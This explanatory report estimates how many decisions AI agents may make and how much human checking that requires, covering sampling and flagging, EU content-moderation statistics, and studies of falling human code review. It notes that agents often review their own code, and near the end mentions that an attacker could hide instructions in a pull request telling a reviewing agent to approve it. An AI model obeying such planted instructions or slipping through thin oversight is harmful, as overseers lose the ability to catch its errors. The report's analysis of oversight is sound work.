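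Surveys give a better idea of how far companies have got with agents. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for the consulting firm McKinsey. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. No more than 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in any single function, such as IT or human resources.

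These are again shares of organisations, but they allow a rough test of the 15%. If all large companies make the same number of decisions, and the 60% that aren't scaling agents delegate none, the other 40% would have to delegate 37.5% of their decisions for the average to reach 15%. That seems unlikely for companies that may use agents widely in only one or two departments. If 80% of large companies were scaling agents by 2028, they would each need to delegate about 19%, which is more plausible but still high.

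Tinkoff and colleagues also found that companies had overestimated AI's effect on jobs. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce over the next year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. Job cuts don't directly measure delegation, since a company can delegate many decisions without cutting staff. But this is one of the few comparisons of what companies expected from AI with what they later reported, and it suggests discounting surveys of what companies plan to delegate.

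### An estimate from below

Instead of starting from a worldwide forecast, a company can start from its own staff:

delegated decisions per day = employees × routine decisions per employee per day × share delegated

If a firm has 1,000 office staff who each make 50 routine decisions a day, and agents take over 15% of those decisions, the agents would make 7,500 decisions a day (1,000 × 50 × 0.15), or about 1.9 million over 250 working days. The number of staff, the decisions per person and the share delegated are all assumptions. The 15% is borrowed from Gartner, and the 50 is a round number, equivalent to about one decision every ten minutes in an eight-hour day.

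Other values are just as defensible. An employee might make 10 decisions a day if only choices that need some thought count. The number could be 200, or one every two and a half minutes, if sorting each email and updating each record count too. The share made by agents could be 5% at a cautious company and 30% at an enthusiastic one.

| Routine decisions per employee per day | 5% delegated | 15% delegated | 30% delegated |
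|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 7,500 | 15,000 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |

The highest estimate is 120 times the lowest. Decisions per employee account for a factor of 20 and the share delegated for a factor of 6. If the firm knew it would delegate 15%, the estimate would still range from 1,500 to 30,000 a day. If it knew instead that its staff make 50 routine decisions each, the range would shrink to between 2,500 and 15,000. Here the firm would learn more by counting its decisions than by pinning down the share, which is what forecasters argue about.

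That conclusion depends on the ranges. If the share could be anything from 1% to 50%, which may be realistic for a forecast several years ahead, it would contribute a factor of 50 and become the larger unknown. A company can at least start working on the count today, whereas nobody can look up the share for 2028.

The two unknowns also affect each other, because small, simple choices are the easiest to delegate. Suppose an employee makes 20 decisions a day that need thought and 180 trivial ones, and an agent takes over 2 that need thought and 100 trivial ones. The agent's share is 10% (2 of 20) if only decisions that need thought are counted, and 51% (102 of 200) if all of them are. A company that uses a broad definition of "decision" should therefore also expect a higher share, which moves its estimate towards the bottom right of the table.

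The example firm also shows how much IDC's actions differ from decisions of this kind. At 7.5 delegated decisions per employee per day, reaching 217 billion a day would take about 29 billion office workers, more than three times the number of people alive. Even at the table's maximum of 60 per employee, it would take about 3.6 billion workers. So either most of IDC's actions are small steps within a decision, or agents will do a great deal of work that no employee does today.

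Additional work of that sort would also raise the firm's figures, because the formula assumes that agents take over decisions from employees. If employees keep making all 50,000 of their decisions and agents make additional ones, a 15% share means about 8,800 agent decisions a day instead of 7,500, and a 30% share means about 21,400 instead of 15,000.

Decisions per employee is a vague measure, so a firm can instead count the decisions its systems already record. Suppose it receives 5,000 support tickets, 1,000 refund requests and 300 expense claims a day, and plans to let agents handle 60% of the tickets, 40% of the refunds and 10% of the claims. Agents would then make 3,000 + 400 + 30 = 3,430 decisions a day. This count leaves out every choice that nobody records, so it would be a poor test of Gartner's 15%. It is more useful than any published forecast for planning oversight, because a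 person could open and check each case, and the firm can decide separately how many refunds and how many tickets to check.

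## How many human checks would these volumes require?

If people spent two minutes checking each of the 7,500 decisions that agents make daily in the example firm, the firm would need about 36 full-time reviewers. It would need far fewer if they checked only a random sample, the cases that a program flags, or the actions that nobody can undo, but each of these methods lets some errors through. Social media platforms in the EU already have this problem with millions of decisions a day, and the largest say they leave most of them to software.

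### The review-load formula

The number of human hours that checking takes follows from a short formula:

hours = decisions × share checked × minutes per check / 60

Checking all of the example firm's assumed 7,500 daily decisions at two minutes each takes 7,500 × 2 / 60 = 250 hours a day. A reviewer who spends seven hours a day on checks can review 210 decisions, so the firm needs 36 reviewers.

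Whether delegation is still worthwhile depends on how long the decisions took before. If an employee needed five minutes for each one, the agents save 625 hours a day, but checking every decision takes 250 hours, or 40% of the time saved.

| Minutes per check | Hours a day | Reviewers | Share of the saved time used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 9 | 10% |
| 2 | 250 | 36 | 40% |
| 5 | 625 | 90 | 100% |

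A reviewer may need only two minutes to read an agent's summary of a refund and look up the order. But to judge whether the agent understood a long complaint, the reviewer may have to read everything the agent read, and then the check takes about as long as the decision used to. Reviewers also need time to correct the mistakes they find. If they reject 3% of the decisions and spend five minutes deciding each of those cases themselves, their total workload grows by about 19 hours a day, to 43% of the saved time.

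The number of decisions is the least certain part of the calculation. The earlier estimates for this firm ranged from 500 to 60,000 a day, which would take 17 to 2,000 hours to check at two minutes each. But the highest estimate is based on an employee making 200 decisions in an eight-hour day, or at most 2.4 minutes per decision. A two-minute check would use up at least 83% of the time saved by delegating such a decision, so checking each one is hardly worthwhile.

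Checking every tool call is even less realistic. IDC forecasts 217 billion agent actions a day, and spending two minutes reviewing each one would require about a billion full-time reviewers.

The formula works for code too, with pull requests in place of decisions. If agents open 20 pull requests a week and each takes half an hour to review, the review load is 10 hours a week. If the agents start writing pull requests that take twice as long to review, the same 20 requests take 20 hours.

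### Why reviewers need spare time

With 36 reviewers, the firm has 252 hours a day for 250 hours of work. If one reviewer is ill, the other 35 can check 7,350 cases, leaving 150 unchecked at the end of the day.

Even a fully staffed team can have long queues. In the simplest model, a single reviewer takes cases in order, the cases arrive at random times, and some checks take much longer than others. The average time until a case is cleared, including both the wait and the check itself, is then:

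average time to clearance = checking time / (1 − utilisation)

Utilisation is the proportion of working time the reviewer is busy. At 80%, a case takes on average five times the checking time to clear, including the wait, so a case that needs a two-minute check clears in 10 minutes. At 95%, it takes 20 times the checking time, or 40 minutes. Waits grow because cases sometimes arrive in bunches, and a reviewer who is nearly always busy has little spare time to catch up. If cases arrive faster than the reviewer can check them, the backlog keeps growing.

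A team can do much better by sharing one queue, because a case then waits only while every reviewer is busy. In the same model, 36 reviewers with a shared queue clear the average case in under 10 minutes while busy 99% of the time. This assumes that any reviewer can handle any case and that cases arrive at the same average rate all day. If refunds and expense claims require different knowledge, the team is effectively two smaller teams, each with its own queue. If the agents work overnight and submit all 7,500 cases at 9 a.m., the last customer waits until the end of the day.

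Planning for about 80% utilisation would be prudent, which means 45 reviewers instead of 36. Delays matter most when the agent must wait for approval before acting. When people check afterwards, nobody has to wait, but a backlog gives the agent more time to repeat a mistake before anyone notices.

### Checking a random sample

Sampling shows how often the agents make mistakes, at a small fraction of the cost of checking everything. The chance that a random sample contains no errors is:

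chance of no errors = (1 − error rate)^number of checks

A firm that checks 3,000 decisions and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 0.1%. If the rate were 0.1%, a sample of that size would have about a 5% chance of containing no errors. When a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by the number of checks gives roughly the highest error rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence.

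These 3,000 checks take 100 hours. The firm could spread them over ten working days at 300 a day, which would take fewer than two reviewers. If the error rate is 1%, one day's checks have a 95% chance of including at least one error. That chance drops to 3% if the error rate is 0.01%, and the firm would then need more than a month of daily samples, on average, to find one error.

A random sample of all cases can also miss problems with a less common kind of decision. In the count from recorded cases, the agents handled 3,000 support tickets a day but only 30 expense claims, so a random sample of 300 cases would include about three claims. To get the same assurance for claims alone, the firm would have to check 300 of them, which means every claim for 10 working days.

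However, sampling leaves most errors in place. At an error rate of 1%, the agents make 75 mistakes a day, and a sample of 300 catches three on average. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they miss half, 3,000 checks that find no errors only show that the error rate is below about 0.2%.

### Checking what a program flags

The firm could use a program to flag suspicious cases for a person to check, instead of picking cases at random. The program could be another AI model or a set of simple rules, such as flagging any refund above a certain amount. Suppose the agents get 0.1% of decisions wrong, and the program flags 90% of the wrong decisions but also 5% of the correct ones.

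| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 6.75 | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| Correct decisions | 374.6 | 7,117.9 | 7,492.5 |
| Total | 381.4 | 7,118.6 | 7,500 |

Reviewers then have about 381 cases a day to check, which takes less than 13 hours. Fewer than 7 of these cases are real errors. Correct decisions are so much more common than errors that, even with a 5% false-alarm rate, reviewers see about 55 false alarms for each real error, which makes it tempting to approve everything.

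The firm could set the program to flag fewer cases. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of cases without errors and still caught 90% of errors, reviewers would have only 82 cases a day to check, and about one in 12 would be a real error. However, a program set this way would usually miss more errors.

It's hard to know whether the program catches 90% of errors. The errors it misses are among the 7,119 cases that nobody looks at, and they make up only about 0.01% of those cases. To have a 95% chance of finding even one, reviewers would need to check about 28,000 unflagged cases at random, which would take about 950 hours. A quicker test is to give the program 100 deliberately wrong decisions and count how many it flags, but planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones agents make.

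### Checking only what nobody can undo

A third option is to have people approve only irreversible actions. Anthropic reported that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible. If the same share of the example firm's decisions were irreversible, people would have 60 to check each day, which would take two hours of work.

That figure may not carry over, because one decision can involve many tool calls. If each of the 7,500 decisions takes 20 calls, the agents make 150,000 calls a day, and 0.8% of those is 1,200. If no decision involves more than one irreversible call, reviewers would have 1,200 decisions to check, which would take 40 hours. The share of calls that are irreversible also depends on the kind of work. Many of the calls in Anthropic's study were for software engineering, where developers can usually restore an earlier version of a file. But if every refund ends with an email to the customer,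 which can't be unsent, the firm would again have to check every refund.

A firm would do better to decide for itself which actions need human approval. It might treat a routine confirmation email as harmless but require approval for deleting an account or sending money abroad.

The table compares these options for the example firm, assuming that 0.1% of decisions are wrong, that errors are equally common in reversible and irreversible actions, and that reviewers catch every error in the decisions they check.

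| What people check | Cases a day | Hours a day | Errors that get past, out of 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 7,500 | 250 | 0 |
| A random sample | 300 | 10 | 7.2 |
| Flagged cases | 381 | 13 | 0.75 |
| Irreversible actions, if 0.8% of decisions | 60 | 2 | 7.44 |

Flagging looks best here, but only if the program performs as assumed. Leaving reversible errors unchecked may be acceptable if someone notices them later. Customers will probably complain if they are wrongly refused a refund, but probably not if they are wrongly given one.

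The firm can also combine the three checks. Even with no overlap, they come to 741 cases a day, or about 25 hours of review, which four reviewers could handle. The random sample would also give the firm some evidence of what the other two checks miss.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

A firm's agents often run the same model with the same instructions, which makes them much more likely than employees to make the same mistake in every similar case. If 36 employees misread a new returns policy, they will probably misread it in different ways, and some will ask a colleague. The answers of identical agents can vary a little by chance, but a missing instruction affects all of them.

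Suppose the firm stops giving refunds on sale items, but nobody updates the agents' instructions. The next day the agents wrongly refund 75 sale items, which is 1% of their decisions. If 36 reviewers split the checking of all decisions between them, each sees about two of these errors and may correct them without noticing the pattern. The firm needs a way for reviewers to compare what they find.

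Even when errors are alike, a random sample is just as likely to include one, because the chance depends on how many errors there are. Finding one is more useful, since correcting the instructions prevents all the others. But a good record is less reassuring when errors arrive together, because last month's 3,000 clean checks are no evidence about a policy that changed this morning. The firm should therefore sample more heavily after any change to the rules, the instructions or the model.

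Flagging can miss every error of one type. A program that catches 90% of errors might catch 90% of each type, or all of nine equally common types and none of the tenth. Errors of the tenth type would then continue until a customer or employee noticed them. Such a gap is more likely if the flagging program uses the same model as the agents, because it may make the same mistakes.

Repetition also weakens the case for leaving reversible actions unchecked. An employee can easily reverse one mistaken refund, but if agents issue 2,000 before anyone notices, reversing them at five minutes each takes 167 hours, and some customers will already have spent the money. The firm could limit this damage by having a person check the first 20 decisions of any new type and pausing the agents when they make unusually many similar decisions in a short time.

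### Bulk decisions on social media

Content moderation tests this arithmetic in practice. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes or restricts a user's content must explain why in a "statement of reasons", according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Platforms must also send these statements to a public database and report the error rates of their automated systems. Much of this automation is simpler than an AI agent, but checking it poses a similar problem.

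The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* recorded 3.8 billion decisions from 367 platforms in the 180 days to early September 2026, or about 21 million a day. Spending two minutes checking each one would take 705,000 hours a day and require about 100,000 reviewers working with no days off. Most of these decisions probably have little to do with social media. A private dashboard built on the same data, also called *DSA Transparency Database*, shows that a few marketplaces dominate the total. Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month.

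*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found 630 million recorded decisions across the eight largest social media platforms in the EU for the second half of 2025. Checking each decision for two minutes would take about 24,000 moderators, if each worked 125 seven-hour days in half a year.

The platforms have far fewer moderators than that. Social Media Today (2026) reports that TikTok had 3,738 for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024. It also reports that Meta's number fell from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900 in its latest report, possibly because the company is replacing moderators with AI systems.

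TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. At two minutes each, checking every removal would have taken about 3,960 moderators, only slightly more than it had. But moderators also review content that they leave up, which removal counts exclude. TikTok also restricts content in other ways, such as limiting who can see it. According to figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected, it took 259 million actions on its own initiative in the second half of 2025, and checking all of those would have required about 9,900 moderators. TikTok therefore had too few moderators to check everything, but that doesn't fully explain why people reviewed only about 6% of removals, which was also a choice about cost and how far to trust the software.

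TikTok says 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were confirmed as correct, according to Social Media Today. If the same rate applied to the automated removals in the following half-year, about 2.3 million were wrong, or 13,000 a day. TikTok's total removals have also risen steeply. Its *Digital Services Act* (2025) lists 27.8 million removals in the first half of 2025 and claims 99.2% accuracy. The EU changed its reporting rules in between, so some of the increase may reflect a different way of counting.

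### How much of moderation is automated?

The Commission's database classes 43% of decisions as fully automated, but this figure depends on how platforms label them. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok labelled 91% of its decisions as fully automated, while Facebook and Instagram labelled none of theirs that way, even though their owner, Meta, reports extensive automation elsewhere. X labelled nearly all its decisions as not automated, but it also recorded nearly all of them on the day the content appeared, which the researchers consider implausible for manual work.

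The database's count of decisions is also unreliable. YouTube reported taking 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative, but only 170,000 of them appear in the database. LinkedIn reported 4 million, compared with 150,000 in the database. An outsider who applied the review-load formula to the database would underestimate the load at these two platforms by a large factor.

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the EU in the first half of 2025, shows that automation varies greatly with the type of decision. Software made 99% of spam removals, but only 15% of removals for bullying and harassment and 11% of those for violence and incitement. Meta seems to rely more on people when context matters.

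Meta also uses several of the methods described above. Its software selects content for human review based on how severe the possible violation is, how fast the content is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. The company regularly audits random samples of decisions made by both software and people. Before fully launching a new tool, Meta has it record the actions it would take, without taking them, and people assess the results.

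Repeated errors are a particular risk with one of Meta's methods, which compares new posts with a list of material the company has already judged to break its rules. If someone puts a harmless picture on the list by mistake, the software typically removes every copy of it. Meta therefore watches for entries that lead to an unusual number of successful appeals and reviews them again. A human reviewer's mistake can also be repeated. People review all legal notices about illegal content on Facebook, but when several notices concern the same content, Meta applies the first reviewer's decision to all of them.

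A single percentage is a poor measure of how well a flagging program works. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for its automated moderation of user content, but the system's recall, the proportion of violations it catches, was only 0.15%. Accuracy can be high despite such low recall because nearly all content is harmless, so a system that flags almost nothing still classifies most items correctly. Facebook reported a recall of 52% and a precision of 96%, meaning that 96% of the items its system flagged were violations.

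### What appeals reveal about errors

Platforms also find errors when affected users appeal. Over two years, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions in the EU, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so this doesn't mean that 30% of all decisions were wrong.

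Facebook's figures for the first half of 2025 show how much this matters.

| | Content removals | Account terminations |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 23.8 million | 108.7 million |
| Automated | 81% | 97% |
| Complaints | 2.25 million | 3.80 million |
| Restored after a complaint | 786,000 | 862,000 |
| Restored, as a share of complaints | 35% | 23% |
| Restored, as a share of decisions | 3.3% | 0.8% |

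If every restoration corrected an error and every removal that nobody appealed was correct, 3.3% of Facebook's content removals were wrong. If the removals nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the figure would be 35%. The true rate is probably between the two, but Meta would have to publish the results of its random audits to narrow the range, because appeals alone can't. Both percentages are approximate, since some appeals concern decisions from earlier periods.

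Meta's preferred indicator is the proportion of automated decisions that it later reverses, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. Meta calls this an approximate measure of error, because some reversed decisions weren't errors and it doesn't reverse every error. For ordinary posts and comments on Facebook, the rate was higher in every language, ranging from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The combined figure is probably lower because it includes other decisions that Meta seldom reverses, such as the termination of fake accounts.

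Language also limits how far a platform can share work among its moderators. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, reports that Facebook and Instagram together had 2,961 moderators who spoke Spanish in the second half of 2025, but only three who spoke Estonian, two who spoke Latvian and one who spoke Maltese. A queue of posts in Maltese can grow long while moderators for other languages have time to spare. A lack of staff may not explain the high reversal rate in Maltese, since the rate in Estonian was only 6.4%, compared with 20.6% in Spanish. A low rate could mean that the software makes few mistakes in a language, or that few people complain.

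Users who disagree with the result of an appeal can go to an independent dispute body. The European Commission reports that in the first half of 2025 these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Users who go this far are an even more selective group than those who appeal, and their disputes are very few compared with the millions of complaints to Facebook alone. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, accepted disputes over removed content and suspended accounts only if the platform had acted within the past six months, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

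Appeals are useful because the people affected find the errors, but someone still has to consider each complaint. At two minutes each, the 6 million complaints in the table would take about 200,000 hours, or half a year's work for about 230 moderators.

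## What has happened to human checking as agents do more of the work?

As AI came to write most of the code at one software company, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person commented fell by almost half. The decline in public repositories is smaller and less consistent. Users of coding agents also approve fewer actions in advance as they gain experience, though they interrupt the agent more often. The studies seldom measure the errors people miss, so it is harder to tell whether more get through as a result.

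### One company's attempt to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that makes customer-support software for other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the several hundred people in research and development and set a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for coding tools and didn't limit their use. It gave the researchers its records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, but took no part in the analysis.

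He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output of pull requests before and after the developer started using AI. Comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because early adopters already opened far more pull requests than their coworkers. To estimate how much a developer's output would have changed anyway, the researchers used the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, a rise of 30%, while those coworkers' output rises by 10%, the estimated effect of AI is 1.3 / 1.1 ≈ 1.18, an increase of about 18%.

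This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without AI the developer's output would have changed as the colleagues' did. Developers' output was flat in the months before they adopted AI, which gives that assumption some support. But the method can't rule out that some developers changed their working habits in the same month they started using AI.

Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12%, and the gain grew with use to about 1.5 times the earlier level by April 2026. The raw average more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3 requests per active developer per month, but that increase also reflects everything else that changed at the company. The size of the effect is uncertain. A simple model puts the average effect of adoption at 42%, while two stricter methods give 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. Reviewers had to handle the additional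 requests whatever had caused them.

### How reviewers handled twice the load

By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

The company made up most of the difference with AI review. The share of requests that an AI program reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, overtaking human review within months of the chief technology officer's email. Human reviewers also left written comments on a smaller share of requests, down from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without any written comment stayed at about half of all requests.

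These percentages don't show how the amounts changed. If the earlier shares hold for early 2025, the amounts for every 1,000 requests the company had then are roughly as follows.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 | 3.1 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 390 | 650 | 1.7 |
| Silently approved | 500 | 1,460 | 2.9 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 110 | 990 | 9 |

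Reviewers as a group commented on more requests than before, but there were also 1.5 times as many reviewers. On average, each one commented on only slightly more requests and silently approved almost twice as many. He and colleagues found a similar pattern in individual records. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. It looks as if each reviewer had a fairly fixed amount of time for detailed feedback, and the remaining requests were approved quickly, left to software or not reviewed at all.

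A reviewer can approve a pull request without comment after reading it carefully and finding no problems. But the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines over the same period, so one would expect reviewers to find more to comment on.

Compared with other requests by the same author in the same month, and allowing for size, AI-authored requests were about as likely to have a human reviewer and drew about 9% more human comments. They also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge. The drop in coverage therefore seems to have affected the company's code in general, with or without the AI label.

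The company's overall waiting times fell after a peak in 2025 because more requests skipped detailed human review, some of them through automatic approval, which the company introduced towards the end of the study. Across all merged requests, the time within which 90% were finished rose to about 66 hours before falling. For requests that a person reviewed with written comments, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

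### Why flat revert rates do not show that quality held

If weaker review had let many more bad changes through, developers should have had to undo more of them. At the company, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They don't claim that quality didn't decline, and there are several reasons not to.

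The share of requests that are reverts can fall while the number of reverts rises. At the level of AI use in April 2026, a developer's reverts had grown 1.4-fold and their total requests 1.8-fold. If 2 of every 100 requests used to be reverts, there would now be 2.8 in 180. The share drops from 2% to about 1.6%, but the team has 40% more reverts to deal with.

Developers also revert a change only if someone notices the problem and decides that undoing it is the best fix. With fewer people reading the code, fewer may notice. AI makes it easier to patch a faulty change instead of undoing it, and a patch wouldn't count as a revert. Bug-fix requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than requests overall. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether these requests fixed old bugs or new ones.

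In one test, developers opened a bug fix in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often in the week after merging an AI-authored request than after merging other requests. But they also opened a request for a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than repairing AI's mistakes. The test can't link a fix to the change that made it necessary, because the data don't show which files each request touched.

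The study was too short to detect some kinds of damage. Code can work for years and still be hard to change, and a security hole may cause no trouble until someone exploits it. The company may also have labeled mostly safer changes as AI-authored, which would make AI-authored code look better than it is.

This company's experience may not carry over to others because it was unusually well placed. It was keen on AI, did not cap spending and had many new repositories. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. A bank with twenty-year-old code might see a much smaller rise in pull requests, which would put less pressure on its reviewers. It might also have no AI reviewers, in which case the pull requests would wait for human ones.

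The company's goal of merging more requests may also have mattered, because it gave everyone, including reviewers, a reason to approve quickly. The study covers only one company, so it can't separate the effect of AI on review from the effect of the company's own decisions about what people had to review.

### Review in AI developers' public repositories

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) looked for the same decline in 2,135 public repositories belonging to 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. They compared the first quarter of 2024, in which they found no AI markers, with the nine months to June 2026.

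The share of pull requests with a marker or other traceable sign of AI rose from 3.0% in the last quarter of 2025 to 16.8% in the second quarter of 2026. As with other marker counts, the real share of AI-assisted requests is probably higher, but the researchers left out organisations with almost no visible AI use, which pushes the figure up.

The researchers treated 42 accounts separately as "fleet operators" because each had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. They assumed that these accounts used automation to submit so many, but did not check whether the automation was AI.

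| Merged pull requests | Reviewed by a person, March 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, March 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of AI | 78% | 79% | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Signs of AI | (none found) | 71% | (none found) | 1.4 |
| Fleet operators | 48% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Across all three groups, people reviewed about 77% of merged requests in March 2024 and 68% in June 2026. Without the fleet operators, coverage fell only from 78% to 77%. Nearly all of the decline therefore comes from the fleet operators, a few dozen accounts whose share of merged requests grew from under 5% to over 15%. Much of the decline also comes from repositories that were new or had previously been less active. In the 332 repositories active in every quarter of the study, coverage of the fleet operators' requests fell only from 49% to 44%.

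The gap of about eight points between pull requests with and without signs of AI depends on how the average is calculated. The table counts every pull request equally, so repositories with many requests dominate the average. Bodkin and colleagues also calculated a rate for each repository and weighted those rates by the number of regular contributors. With this method, both groups had a rate of 78% in June 2026.

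For example, suppose nine developers work on one repository, where people review 90 of 100 AI-written requests, and a single developer runs another, where people review 450 of 900. Counted by request, human coverage is 540 of 1,000, or 54%. Weighted by contributors, it is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50%, or 86%. The weighted figure better describes the repositories where most developers work, but the count by request gives a better estimate of how much AI-written code nobody has looked at. The gap disappears with weighting, which suggests that AI-written requests are concentrated in busy repositories with little review, and that most projects review them at least as much as other code. This fits what He and colleagues found inside their company.

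Comments per thousand lines fell by more than half even for requests without signs of AI. Much of that drop came from requests getting longer. The average reviewed request in this group grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while comments per request fell by only about a quarter, from 1.4 to 1.1. Requests with signs of AI averaged about 770 lines and also received 1.1 comments on average. Some of the added lines may be in automatically generated files, which reviewers would reasonably skip. But if most of the lines need reading, a reviewer who writes the same number of comments on twice as much code is probably reading less closely.

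Bodkin and colleagues propose a different kind of check called a comprehension audit. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work at an AI company and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause that work, and any release that depends on it, until they could. If people fail to understand a quarter of such pieces, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they fail to understand 5%, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. No AI company has tried this. The three researchers are promoting their own proposal, but they also published the alternative weightings that make the decline look smaller.

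A drop in human review would be less worrying if agents' code were as reliable as people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 9,428 pull requests that five coding agents opened in 489 popular Python repositories up to November 2025. It compared 2,275 merged requests by agents with the same number of merged requests by people, and found that the agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as people's or less often. Most of the differences were not statistically significant.

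This agrees with the flat revert rates at He and colleagues' company, but it is weak evidence that projects can go without human reviewers. The comparison covers only merged requests, and the projects had already turned down 23% of what the agents submitted, so it measures the combined performance of the agents and the projects' checks. The agents also worked mostly on repetitive, well-defined tasks, which probably carry less risk of bugs.

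The two studies differ on how readily projects accept agents' work. The company merged AI-authored requests as often as others. The public projects merged 90% of requests from OpenAI's Codex but only 38% of those from another agent, Devin, and about 55% of all requests from agents other than Codex. A company's developers usually answer to their colleagues for what their agents submit, whereas the maintainer of a public project may not know the person behind a request.

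### Should agents replace human reviewers?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that software teams should stop requiring human review for most changes. The paper relies on earlier research and contains no new data.

Code review is meant to find defects, enforce a common style, pass on knowledge and keep the team aware of how the code is changing. Monperrus claims that agents can now do all of this more cheaply. An agent is available at any time of day and can read the whole file, the tests and the history of every function a change touches, while a human reviewer usually reads only the changed lines. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and often wait more than a day for useful feedback on their own changes.

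Monperrus also thinks that having agents write code and people review it can't last. AI can produce hundreds of plausible lines containing subtle errors, which people are unlikely to find by reading, so reviewers approve whatever looks right and passes the tests. Their capacity also doesn't grow with the agents' output, so the queue gets longer and they have even less time for each request. In his view, this kind of review loses the productivity gain without providing real assurance.

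Monperrus would still have people approve high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible. A second, independent agent would review everything else and refer uncertain cases to a person.

The part of Monperrus's argument about capacity is well supported. The company in He and colleagues' study had the growing load, slow queue and silent approvals that he predicts. Monperrus's evidence that agents review as well as people is much weaker. He cites studies of review software from 2022 and 2023, and a benchmark on which the best agents fix more than 80% of reported problems. That benchmark doesn't test whether agents can notice problems that nobody has reported, which reviewers need to do.

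Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects from 2022 to November 2025, and checked which suggested code changes ended up in the merged code. Developers adopted 56.5% of the changes that people suggested and 16.6% of those that AI agents suggested.

Agents made 88,011 suggestions and human reviewers made 25,673. Developers adopted about the same number from each, roughly 14,600 from agents and 14,500 from people, so they adopted a much higher share of the human suggestions. They left about five agent suggestions unused for each one they adopted. Whether the agents' suggestions are worth reading through depends on how quickly developers can recognise a bad one.

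A suggestion can also be useful without being adopted. Zhong and colleagues looked at 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply. In 28.7% of cases the suggestion was wrong, but in 24.0% the developer fixed the problem another way. But the sample can't explain most unadopted suggestions, because over 85% of the conversations that an agent started got no reply.

The study casts more doubt on the claim that agents serve every purpose of review. Over 95% of the agents' comments were about defects in the code or ways to improve it. When people reviewed code written by other people, 31% of their opening comments asked what the change was for or why the author had made it, and others explained how the project does things. Such questions help a team keep track of its own code. Monperrus suggests that agents could write explanations for the team whenever a change is merged. He accepts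 that informal conversations would be lost and recommends mentoring and pair programming to make up for them.

His plan also depends on the reviewing agent being independent of the one that wrote the code. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the agent reviewed its own work. Monperrus acknowledges that an agent may overlook the kinds of mistake it tends to make, and recommends using several models. He also concedes that an attacker could hide instructions in a pull request telling the reviewing agent to approve it, and that nobody has a complete defence against this.

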